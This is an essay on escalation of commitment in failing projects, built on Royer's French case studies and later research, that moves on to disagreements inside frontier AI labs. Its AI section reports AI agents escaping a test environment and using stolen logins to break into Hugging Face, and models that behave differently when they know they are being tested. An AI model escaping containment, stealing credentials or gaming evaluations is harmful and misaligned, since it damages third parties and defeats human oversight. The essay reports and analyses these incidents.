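A bonus for stopping a project, like a promise that nobody will be blamed, should work best on people who already suspect that the project has failed. True believers expect to gain far more from success, so the bonus has little effect on them. A bonus large enough to tempt them might also tempt people to abandon good projects. Kill criteria set early are a more promising way to counter collective belief.

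Appointed sceptics work only if people keep using them. After 1973, according to the National Institute for Public Policy, Israeli intelligence adopted a list of war indicators that analysts were to check regardless of what they thought the enemy intended. That practice had eroded by 2023. In the hours before Hamas attacked that year, several dozen of its members activated Israeli SIM cards, and senior Israeli officials discussed this by telephone without treating it as a sign that Hamas was mobilising.

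### What an appointed sceptic needs

The table compares some of the sceptics in these cases with two who succeeded: Essilor's new head of research and the audit manager who told Keil about getting a dangerous computer system cancelled.

| Sceptic | Official critic? | Access to the top | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| George Ball | Only in name | Yes | Detailed forecasts and arguments | Johnson listened and sent more troops |
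| Israeli review unit, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Mainly a strategic argument | Leaders kept their assessment |
| Israeli sergeant and border soldiers | No | No | Direct observations | Superiors dismissed them |
| Essilor's head of research | No | Yes | His own assessment, then a market study | Top management ordered a review, then stopped |
| Audit manager | Yes | Yes, through the audit director | Technical risks to core processes | The board cancelled the system |

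Sincerity makes dissent more persuasive in the laboratory, but it wasn't enough for Ball or the Israeli soldiers. Access wasn't enough for Ball or the review unit either. The audit manager's case shows that an assigned critic can succeed, at least when the job is to investigate and the critic is free to reach either conclusion.

The successful sceptics had access to the people in charge and evidence about a specific decision, and those people then had to do something about it. Essilor's managers at least ordered a study that could prove their critic right. Johnson and the Israeli commanders could listen to a warning and carry on without saying what result would change their minds. A duty to answer in writing, and to say what evidence would justify stopping, would have made that harder. This is an inference from a few well-known cases, and none of these experiments tested such a duty.

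None of them gave the critic the power to stop a project, either. With that power, Ball would not have needed to persuade Johnson, but the decision would have been left to one fallible person. For example, a sceptic with that power at Sony in 1979 could have cancelled the Walkman.

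## How far can the account be trusted, and when is persistence right?

Royer studied two failed projects, which is a sensible way to learn how a company hangs on to a bad product. But studying only failures can't show how dangerous shared conviction is, because companies also succeed with products whose backers were just as convinced. Essilor itself had done so with its Varilux lens, which a researcher could easily have mistaken for a failure while sales were still slow.

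Royer had no successful projects for comparison, so she could describe how belief kept two projects going but not how much it raises the risk of failure. If nine out of ten failed projects had teams of believers, but nine out of ten successful ones did too, a company could learn nothing about a project's prospects from the strength of its team's belief.

Her claim that failing projects rarely stop without an exit champion has the same weakness. Testing it would require a list of failing projects that includes the ones companies dropped after a few months because the figures were poor and few people objected. Those projects leave few documents and few people with much to say about them. Researchers usually study projects that lasted for years, which are the ones most likely to have needed someone to end them.

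The interviews are a further problem. Managers at both companies told Royer that their faith had blinded them. They may have been right, but this is also a fairly comfortable explanation, since it lets them admit a mistake without admitting that anyone kept quiet to protect a career. Documents from the time can't show which explanation is correct, because a manager who was hiding doubts would have written the same optimistic memos as one who had none.

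### Were the projects doomed?

A project can be worth backing even if it will probably fail. Suppose finishing a product would cost another 10 million francs, and the product has a one in four chance of earning 60 million and otherwise earns nothing. On average it brings in 15 million, so the company should go ahead, even though its managers will probably look foolish afterwards.

Royer acknowledged in her opening lines that "hindsight is 20/20". She also conceded that Essilor's managers probably could not have known, at least for a while, that the composite lens would not repeat the success of Varilux. She returned to the question ten years later in *Escalade de l'engagement et erreur de décision* (2013), which reviewed psychological and economic work on escalation and paid particular attention to the few researchers who doubt that it should count as an error.

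The best reply to the charge of hindsight is that the warnings came before the outcome was known. Corning's report, the doubled production costs and the shortened durability test all came before Essilor sold any lenses, and Lafarge built its factory without meeting its own conditions. Shortening the test was a poor decision when Essilor made it, and would have been even if the lens had gone on to sell 40 million a year.

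This reply works better for some of Royer's claims than for others. The record is good evidence that both companies kept spending without finding out things they could have learned fairly cheaply, but much weaker evidence that the lens was doomed in 1980 or the paper filler in 1988. People also raise warnings and skip tests on products that succeed, and Royer doesn't report how often either happened with Essilor's successful lenses.

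### Belief or responsibility?

The main rival to Royer's explanation is that people persist because they were responsible for the original decision. The two causes are hard to separate because the person who launches a product normally believes in it too. In *Stuck in the Past*, Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin (2006) designed an experiment to separate them.

In one study, 142 people read a case about a company deciding whether to spend $2.5 million on machinery to make an improved truck valve. About two-thirds were MBA students, and the rest were middle managers on an executive course. Everyone read an analyst's optimistic forecast and recorded how well they expected the valve to do.

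One group also decided whether to launch the valve. The researchers told them that success would probably speed their promotion to senior management, and each person who chose to launch became the valve's brand manager. People in the other group gave their estimates anonymously to a boss, who made the decision. In the story, this second group then spent two years on a different project before the company called them back to help review the valve.

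The news at the review was mostly bad. The valve had won a much smaller share of the market than expected because of a production fault that nobody could fix. The market had grown faster than forecast and the sales force was happy, but the analyst had said that market share accounted for 70% of the valve's success and market growth for only 8%. The participants had figures proving that the company would do better to sell the machinery than to carry on. Researchers had shown 20 academic experts the figures from an earlier version of the exercise, and all 20 chose to stop.

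Biyalogorsky and colleagues excluded twelve people who had decided against a launch or whose forecasts suggested they would have. Of the remaining 130, 68 (52%) carried on with the valve.

The people who had launched the valve were more likely to continue. But once the researchers accounted for what each person now believed about the valve's prospects, having launched it no longer had a statistically significant effect (p = 0.12). The people who had launched it also didn't revise their beliefs differently from the others.

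Participants who had been more optimistic at the start took a rosier view of the same market figures. Participants also changed which figures they considered important, giving more weight to those that were better than expected and less to those that were worse, although nothing in the case suggested that market share now mattered less. Their first impression then influenced their overall judgment again, so they were in effect counting it twice.

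This supports Royer's view that people who persist are often sincere. It doesn't test her idea that belief spreads, because the participants weren't working as a team. It also doesn't show that responsibility is harmless. The researchers estimated that responsible people had more than twice the odds of carrying on as others with the same beliefs, but the sample was too small to tell whether the difference was due to chance. They also noted that this was one laboratory study and that everyone in it was at least slightly involved, since even the second group had thought hard about the valve and made forecasts.

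#### Newcomers who inherit the belief

The experiment complicates the advice to bring in new people. Members of the second group had no launch to defend and had supposedly spent two years elsewhere, yet those who had once thought well of the valve behaved like the people who had launched it. A manager who takes over a project after years of hearing that it is a winner may already believe it.

Biyalogorsky and colleagues therefore recommend giving the decision to somebody with no prior beliefs about the project. This is hard to combine with Royer's advice, because her exit champions owed some of their credibility to long service, which also gave them time to hear about the project from its admirers. Lafarge's new operations director came from another division, so people may have trusted him as an insider even though he may have missed most of the enthusiasm.

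Replacing the decision-maker doesn't fully solve the problem. Biyalogorsky and colleagues cite a study of commercial lending in which it reduced escalation without ending it. They favour rules for stopping, but they also report an earlier experiment in which some managers set such a rule when they launched a product and then ignored it.

Other research is more encouraging about newcomers. *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment* (Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester, 2026) summarises two experiments from 2024 in which people escalated most when they had set a goal themselves, less when it was assigned to them, and least when they had inherited it. The management researcher Kenneth Dunegan tested the idea in a working organisation and found conditional support for separating responsibility for the first decision from responsibility for later ones.

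#### The case for face-saving

Researchers still treat responsibility and pride as causes of escalation. In *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012) pooled results from a field then more than 35 years old. They concluded that the wish to save face or protect a reputation strongly contributed to escalation. Royer rejected this explanation for Essilor and Lafarge.

The average across many studies can't show what happened in two French companies, but it makes face-saving a more likely explanation to begin with. Royer would therefore need good evidence to rule it out, and interviews with the people involved are not ideal for that. But Biyalogorsky and colleagues criticize earlier experiments for not measuring what people believed before the first decision. Some of the effect attributed to responsibility in those experiments may have come from optimism.

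The two causes may also work together. Schultze (2012) found, contrary to the valve experiment, that people responsible for a decision judged later evidence in a biased way. If that finding holds, responsibility can produce sincere belief, and a manager who starts by defending a decision may come to believe in it.

The classic experiment on responsibility has not replicated well. *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (Staw, 1976) found that people put more money into a failing course of action when they were personally to blame for it. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek and colleagues, 2021) repeated the experiment with 365 people and found no escalation. Participants invested more in the more promising projects. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for Staw.

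So neither explanation has won, and a company would be wise to guard against both.

### A new reason at every stage

*Rethinking Project Escalation* (Berente, Salge and colleagues, 2022) re-examined 15 published cases of large information systems that companies or governments had kept going despite trouble, and found that the reasons for continuing changed along the way. In Royer's account, by contrast, one belief carries a project from beginning to end.

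They sorted these reasons into four kinds, which they call logics. A manager may appeal to money, to the value of innovation, to what engineers say the technology needs, or to rules and the right to decide. Before approval, people talked mainly about innovation and the return on the investment, while afterwards they were more concerned with costs, technical demands and management. In *When commitment to failing projects is perfectly rational* (Zulkey, 2023), Berente gives the example of Denver, which wanted a next-generation airport and was ready to spend whatever that took. He calls such escalation "perfectly rational by some logics".

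Essilor's story can also be read this way. The lens project began with an exciting material and a huge sales forecast, but by 1987 the argument for making another version was that the layers no longer separated.

If Berente and colleagues are right, a sceptic who disproves the current reason for a project may find its supporters have already moved on to another. They also found that management reasons did most to reduce commitment, often after outside criticism or a change of leaders. New leaders ended both projects Royer studied, but in her account their credibility and persistence mattered. The 15 cases don't rule out that much of the effect comes from changing the leader, whatever the new leader is like.

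But "rational by some logics" is a low standard, since almost any decision serves somebody's legitimate purpose. Even if Essilor wanted to protect jobs in its lens factories, it could have found a better way than making lenses that opticians wouldn't buy. All 15 cases are also projects that ran into trouble, so they share the main weakness of Royer's two.

### A project that persistence rescued

Sometimes the believers are right to carry on. *‘Escalation of Commitment’ as a Force for Good* (Priandi, Fernandez and Sandeep, 2020) studies StarApp, an accounting system that an Indonesian treasury agency began to develop in 2010. It was meant to replace separate programs that could share data only when staff transferred files by hand.

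The agency planned to finish StarApp within one budget year. At the end of 2011 it failed its acceptance test because several critical functions did not work properly, and the agency had no time or money left to fix them. A World Bank grant kept the project going. StarApp did not pass the test until 2014, and trials in working offices started in 2015. By 2018 the agency had completely replaced its own old system with StarApp and was starting to extend it to the rest of the government.

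An exit champion who arrived in 2013 would have had a strong case for stopping. The project was planned for one year but was in its fourth without a usable product, and its managers disagreed about whether they wanted one. Some preferred to improve the existing programs, so the team had to work on both under conflicting orders, which one project leader compared to having two suns.

Priandi and colleagues credit the rescue partly to collective beliefs, which helped the team see the mixed evidence hopefully. They call this "perseverance of commitment". But these beliefs were more about duty than success. Team members thought it would be wrong to abandon the people who had started to use StarApp. They also wanted a clear decision. One leader said that if the agency meant to drop the system, it should just order them back to the old one, which a true believer would be unlikely to say.

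The agency also kept its test, and StarApp did not go into working offices until it had passed. The Indonesian team therefore could not declare the product ready just because it was hopeful. Essilor, by contrast, sold a lens that never passed the American test.

The researchers looked back at a project that had succeeded, which is the reverse of Royer's problem. They interviewed 11 people, all of whom knew the first author professionally as an agency employee. They also don't compare the cost of carrying on with the cost of stopping in 2012 and buying or building something else. Persistence produced a working system, but another course might have produced one sooner.

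The case shows why a failed test and several missed deadlines don't prove that a project is hopeless. Priandi and colleagues draw on a 1987 argument by the management researcher Bowen that the evidence in such situations is usually ambiguous. When it is, continuing may be the best choice available, even if it turns out badly.

### The cost of a wrongful stop

A sceptic who can stop projects will sometimes stop good ones. Suppose a company has 100 projects, of which 20 are doomed, and the sceptic stops 80% of the doomed projects and 15% of the sound ones. The sceptic then stops 16 doomed projects and 12 sound ones, so 43% of the stops are wrong even though the sceptic has quite good judgment.

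Whether the company gains from this depends on what the projects are worth:

net result = 16 × further loss from a doomed project − 12 × gain from a sound one

The table gives some examples, in millions.

| Further loss from each doomed project | Gain from each sound project | Saved by 16 correct stops | Given up in 12 wrong stops | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 160 | 60 | +100 |
| 10 | 10 | 160 | 120 | +40 |
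| 10 | 20 | 160 | 240 | −80 |
| 50 | 20 | 800 | 240 | +560 |

The sceptic is worth having as long as a sound project would gain less than one and a third times what a doomed one would lose. Stopping a project avoids only future losses, so stopping Essilor's lens in 1990 saved much less than stopping it in 1980 would have, though by 1990 stopping was also much less likely to be a mistake.

The share of doomed projects matters just as much. If 60 of the 100 were doomed, the same sceptic would make 48 correct stops and only six wrong ones, and would be useful unless a sound project gained more than eight times what a doomed one lost. If only five were doomed, the sceptic would make four correct stops and about 14 wrong ones, and would do more harm than good unless a doomed project lost at least about three and a half times what a sound one gained. Nickel and colleagues cite studies in which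 between 40% and more than 80% of the projects that companies pursued fell short, depending on the industry. On those figures, many companies would benefit from more sceptics.

Averages can mislead, though, when one success pays for everything else. Suppose 79 of the 80 sound projects would each gain 5 million and the last would gain 1 billion, while each doomed project would lose another 10 million. The company ends up 100 million ahead if the sceptic's 12 mistakes don't include the big winner, which is 85% likely, and 895 million behind if they do. Employing the sceptic loses the company about 49 million on average, but most companies that tried it would come out ahead.

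A company that drops a good product usually finds out only if a competitor succeeds with something similar, whereas everybody can see a product fail in the shops. This point, made by Nickel and colleagues, weakens Royer's suggestion that companies celebrate exit champions who saved them millions. In the first example, 12 of the 28 people being celebrated would have cost their company money, and nobody could tell which ones they were.

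Managers who discover that they dropped a promising project may overcorrect. In two experiments with 302 participants, Nickel and colleagues found that this mistake made innovation managers more afraid of regretting another exit. The fear made those who focused strongly on possible gains more likely to persist with a failing project later.

Testing a doubtful project before stopping it can avoid many of these errors. Suppose the company spends 1 million on a study of each of the 28 projects the sceptic objects to. The studies clear ten of the 12 sound projects but wrongly clear two of the 16 doomed ones. If gains and losses are both 10 million per project, the company saves 140 million by stopping 14 doomed projects, gives up 20 million by stopping two sound ones and spends 28 million on studies. That leaves it 92 million ahead, compared with 40 million if it had stopped all 28 without testing.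 If a sound project gains 20 million, the company is 72 million ahead with testing and 80 million behind without it.

Essilor's top management did something like this in 1989, when it refused to stop the lens but ordered a full evaluation. The managers didn't yet know whether the lens would fail, so another year of losses may have been a fair price for finding out, even if the refusal looks stubborn in hindsight. But they could have bought the same marketing study ten years earlier.

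## What do staff at AI labs believe, and what happens when they object?

At Essilor and Lafarge, most of the people in charge expected the product to work, and the few who had doubts stopped voicing them. At the frontier labs, hardly anyone doubts that the product will work, and some employees say publicly that it could kill everybody but keep building it. Three beliefs could explain this: that the technology will succeed, that people can manage its dangers, and that somebody else will build it anyway. A critic may accept one of these beliefs and reject another.

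### Three beliefs that could keep a lab going

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. He has personal reasons to hope so. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. Private hopes also helped belief spread at Essilor, where some people wanted the lens to save jobs.

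Unlike Essilor's critics, who doubted the lens, the labs' critics mostly share the belief in success. Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. When he resigned in September 2026, he warned of superhuman systems that would soon be able to "hack anything". His warning depends on the technology working. A disappointing market study helped end Essilor's lens, but good sales of an AI model would not address Coxon's concern.

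The belief that people can manage the dangers is much more contested. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that the risk of disaster depends on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can look inside them, and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. He rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds, and thought the right choices could make the risks very small.

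Some of his senior staff are less confident. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to act as people intend. He said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) and was not clearly on track to get one (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

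Amodei and Hubinger could both be right, because it may be possible to reduce a risk before anyone knows how. But a lab that keeps building in the meantime is relying on someone finding a way soon enough. Essilor's team similarly relied on solving its problems in time, but it took seven years to stop the layers of its lens from separating and never worked out how to fit the lens into a frame.

The third belief is about rivals. Amodei wrote in September that if Anthropic did not build the technology, people would lose its benefits or authoritarian powers would control it. Marks said companies keep going because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Coxon wrote that his Anthropic colleagues understood the stakes but thought nobody else would act responsibly, "so they must do it themselves, despite the risk". He thought many people at OpenAI had not really taken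 in the stakes.

Someone can hold this belief while being very pessimistic about the project itself. Suppose the chance that AI kills everyone is 12% if a careful lab leaves the field to its rivals. If the lab stays and its rivals copy its safety methods, the risk falls by a quarter, to 9%. An employee could therefore put the risk at 9% and still believe it right to carry on. But an extra competitor also makes every lab hurry. If that raises the risk by a third, it is back at 12% and the careful lab has achieved nothing, and if it raises the risk by more, the lab does harm by staying.

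Nobody has measured either effect, though Amodei acknowledges both. He calls the good one the "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who were drawn to Anthropic by one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He concedes that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. He thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy, and says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. But he founded the company on this theory, so he is poorly placed to judge it. Several labs can also reason this way, each convinced that it is the most careful, and at most one can be right.

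### Why Amodei would slow down but not stop alone

In September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had started to help build the next generation of AI, which could make progress too fast for people to understand or control. The second was an incident OpenAI had disclosed in July. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped their test environment, then used stolen login details to get into computers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

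Amodei proposed three steps, and committed Anthropic to only the first regardless of what others did. Anthropic would give outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, the same kind of continuing access that employees have. The second step was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, some of which would be legally difficult without government support. The third was for democratic governments to seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought coordination could give safety research another year or two while the labs kept their commercial advantage and the United States kept its lead. He stressed that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

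In November he went further and called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes people can build it safely. These are the same three beliefs. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to think safe AI impossible. On paper, then, losing the third belief would be enough to stop the company, but he didn't say what evidence would change its mind. Lafarge's managers similarly promised to withhold money from their factory until the filler was good enough, without saying how good it had to be.

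Money, rather than belief, may explain some of this. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow, had been profitable for two straight quarters and was preparing to go public. A slowdown that kept every company in its current place would suit the leader. Nolan reported that the share sale could value Anthropic at almost $2 trillion.

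Greed alone doesn't easily explain why staff tell the public that their product might kill everyone, since investors are unlikely to welcome the news. But money can also shape what people sincerely think. In Bénabou's model of shared denial, a more attractive prize makes people more likely to explain away bad news. An employee with valuable shares has a financial reason to find the "less responsible competitor" argument persuasive, and may not notice its influence.

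### Open doubt

Coxon announced his resignation on 8 September in seven posts on X. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly, and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said that people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but that executives who had expressed fear to him in private spoke more calmly to the press.

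Hubinger replied publicly that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Marks, posting in a personal capacity, agreed that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction and added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a software developer's blog, Amodei told CNN a few days later that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

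Hubinger's figure is a personal judgment, and no experiment or record of past cases could produce such a number reliably. It is not unusual in the field, though. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and a 10% chance when asked specifically about losing control of AI. Hubinger's estimate is more alarming than the similar percentage suggests because it covers a period of ten years.

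A 10% chance of failure would have been very good odds for Essilor. If an ordinary product fails, its investors lose their own money, and they accepted that risk. A 10% chance of killing everyone means about 800 million deaths on average, and almost none of the people at risk have agreed to it. It is hard to see how anyone could accept that estimate and keep working unless they also believed the risk would be about as high, or higher, if they stopped.

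#### How well does collective belief fit?

Royer's term fits the belief in success fairly well, but it fits the belief in manageable danger less well, because people in senior posts openly dispute that the danger is manageable. Lab staff have also already voiced concern in public. In July, Nolan reports, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs had signed a letter asking for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development.

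Some staff may have kept their doubts to themselves before the replies to Coxon. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted by the blogger paddo, called those replies a preference cascade, in which people reveal a private opinion once they see others doing so. If so, the labs were partly a case of pluralistic ignorance, where each doubter wrongly thinks the others are content. People should act differently once pluralistic ignorance ends, but the companies kept working after the doubts became public. OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, then its most capable public model.

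Bénabou's model doesn't fit neatly either. Claire, the manager in the earlier example, stops work if she accepts the bad news. An AI researcher who accepts it may continue, believing that stopping would only leave the work to somebody worse. So the belief about rivals, more than denial, seems to keep such researchers working. An exit champion would also find that belief harder to challenge, because evidence from inside one company can show that a lens breaks or a model misbehaves, but not what a rival, or China, would do if that company stopped.

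The belief can also become self-fulfilling. If each lab continues because it expects the others to, it gives them evidence that it won't stop. In January 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei described humanity as entering a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable". Coxon asked researchers not to use the idea that it was happening anyway as a reason to put their heads down. He was optimistic that American labs could agree to slow down, especially after the Hugging Face attack, but less hopeful about preventing a global race.

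By late November the disagreement had become a split between staff and management. The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* summarised an Axios article based on more than 20 interviews with people familiar with discussions at the two labs. It reported that rank-and-file researchers and executives disagreed about how fast to go and whether people could be sure of controlling the new models. Some thought people could keep control even if the models became much more capable, while others wanted training to pause. This is compatible with Marks's remark that senior people worry more, since an executive can be very worried and still think stopping would make matters worse.

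Part of the dispute is about evidence. Researchers told Axios that models can recognise when someone is testing them and behave differently. A dangerous model might then pass a safety test as easily as a safe one, so managers would learn little from the result, much as Essilor's managers learned little from its six-month durability test.

### What happened to the people who objected

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI much more capable than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", then joined Anthropic. OpenAI went on building stronger models. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported more departures from OpenAI and Anthropic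 in a single week of February.

#### Coxon

Coxon's first post had 169 million views by 13 September, according to paddo, compared with 6 million for Leike's announcement. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited him with getting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate to support the same bill. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that the speaker of New York's city council had asked him to testify at a hearing on 5 October.

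He gave up his job and, apparently, unvested shares in Anthropic. He had joined the company only that summer, so he knew OpenAI better than the firm he was resigning from. He also worked on making models more capable, not on a safety team. Hubinger and Marks made up for both weaknesses, since they had been closer to the safety work and had no obvious reason to exaggerate its failings.

Coxon had suggested that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published his essay, in which he agreed about the danger but ruled out a halt. The essay had a three-step plan, so Amodei was probably working on it before Coxon posted, and the timing is weak evidence that Coxon caused it.

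#### Robinson

David Robinson left OpenAI a few weeks later, after three and a half years. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He argued in an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He wanted the rigour people expect at a nuclear power plant. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

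Robinson mainly criticized the belief that a lab can deal with dangers as they turn up. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his description of what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system, looks for problems and improves the safeguards. He wrote that this "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as systems become more capable. If a lab halves the number of failures but each one does ten times as much damage, total damage still rises fivefold.

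The objection is reasonable, but trial and error also has merits. Some faults appear only in use, and OpenAI could argue that small failures now will prevent larger ones later. That argument holds only while the failures stay small enough to learn from. Robinson met several of Royer's conditions for an exit champion: he was directly involved, had served a long time by the standards of a young company, and presumably had some credibility with its managers. But he concluded that he could do more from outside.

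#### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Two days before Robinson's essay, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. They had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026). OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*).

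The three replied on 8 October in a four-page letter to the groups that oversee safety at OpenAI. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that they denied leaking to a news site worries about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model. They also denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face incident.

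Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact at OpenAI, said the company told him, though not in writing, that it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang, a programme manager, said the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her access to it for recruiting, and that the IT department had failed to remove her access when she later asked. Balesni had been working with other companies on making sure AI systems can still be monitored. According to ABC News's account of the letter, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed OpenAI had dismissed him, Korbak and Wang for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests.

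OpenAI answered the next day that the three had broken clear policies and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not say what the three had done. It also did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company that trains powerful models has good reason to guard its secrets, and a person can care about safety and still break a rule. The three have an obvious interest in presenting themselves as dissenters, as OpenAI does in denying that they are.

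Staff who don't know which act led to the three losing their jobs may avoid anything similar to what they did, including speaking frankly with outside evaluators. The three said in their letter that former colleagues were already afraid to speak, and they worried that OpenAI would use the affair to justify giving auditors less access. At OpenAI, this work with METR had been a way to get the evidence and allies that an exit champion needs.

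### What employees have changed

Objectors have won some arguments without leaving. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026, Axios) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. OpenAI also backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill on independent auditing in California. Researchers and other employees said they had helped push the company away from resisting regulation. At Anthropic, researchers made it harder for the company to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

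Researchers at AI labs have influence because very few people can do the most advanced work. Companies have offered the best of them hundreds of millions of dollars in pay. An OpenAI investor told Curi that to keep such people, chief executives must put safety first and accept regulation. One source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI.

The employees may be claiming too much credit. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company bases its policy on what it sees in its own technology, and Curi's sources also mentioned public hostility to AI and the recent safety incidents. Companies that expect regulation anyway have a reason to support a version they find acceptable. None of these victories stopped a model. They concerned donations, laws and contracts, and a company can concede on those more easily than on its main product.

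Scarce skills probably don't protect all staff equally. A company that loses a leading pretraining researcher may fall behind its rivals, but losing someone who tests models for danger might even speed up its next release. The staff with the best evidence for stopping may therefore have less bargaining power than those who build the models, unless the builders support them.

### Should worried staff leave?

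Coxon and Robinson resigned, while Hubinger and Marks have so far chosen to stay and speak up. Coxon asked researchers at the labs to consider calling for different conditions, which they can do as employees, but he did not tell them to resign.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it, which he called exit, or try to change it from within, which he called voice. Exit is simple, but the people who care most about quality, and who would have complained the loudest, are often the first to leave. Voice works better when managers fear that the people complaining might leave.

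Suppose 40 of a lab's 100 researchers want to pause training. If 30 of them resign and the lab replaces them with people who are happy to continue, support for a pause falls from 40% to 10%, and the lab becomes less likely to stop. If it can't find replacements, it has lost almost a third of its researchers and will probably have to slow down. So people with rare skills and people who leave together have the strongest case for leaving. A safety tester whom the lab can easily replace has a better reason to stay, provided managers listen.

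Leaving an AI lab doesn't remove anyone from danger. Hirschman discussed organisations whose mistakes harm outsiders as well as members, so people who resign still suffer the consequences. Members therefore have a good reason to stay and try to prevent the worst. But Hirschman saw that this reason gets stronger as the organisation gets worse, and his example was the officials who failed to resign over Vietnam. An employee who stays at a 10% risk because the work is important would have even more reason to stay at 20%. Anyone who reasons this way should probably decide in advance what would make them leave.

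The effect of leaving a lab also depends on where people go. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 because they thought OpenAI's leaders were putting commercial growth ahead of safety. They may have raised standards across the industry, as Amodei argues, but they also created another competitor. Leike, an experienced safety researcher, left OpenAI for Anthropic, another frontier lab. A researcher who instead joined an outside evaluator or a government institute would not strengthen a competitor, but would usually see less of what the labs were doing.

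Exit and voice can also reinforce each other. Hirschman revised his view after East Germany collapsed in 1989, when people fleeing the country encouraged those who stayed behind to protest. Coxon's case is somewhat similar. He could speak freely because he had left, and the public had more reason to believe him because Hubinger and Marks, who had not left, confirmed much of what he said. If the dismissals at OpenAI make employees there less willing to back up a departing colleague, the next person to resign will be easier to ignore.

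## What can safety teams stop, and what have they stopped?

Worried employees have changed their companies' donations and lobbying. Safety staff also have a formal role in the labs' decisions about models, but on paper they mostly test and advise, and executives decide. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic held back several models and paused training several times. Safety staff supplied the evidence for some of these stops, and accidents forced others, but the companies seldom said who made the decision.

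### Who decides on paper

OpenAI first published its rules, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. The framework rates how dangerous a model's abilities are in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. A model rated High needs safeguards before release, and one rated Critical, the top level, also needs them during development. The framework therefore puts few limits on training until a model reaches Critical.

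Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, safety staff test the model and report on its abilities and safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, reviews the reports and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he appoints, then decides and may accept whatever risk remains. The board can reverse that decision. Its Safety and Security Committee can ask for reports and, OpenAI said in 2024, delay a release. Safety staff therefore can't stop a release themselves.

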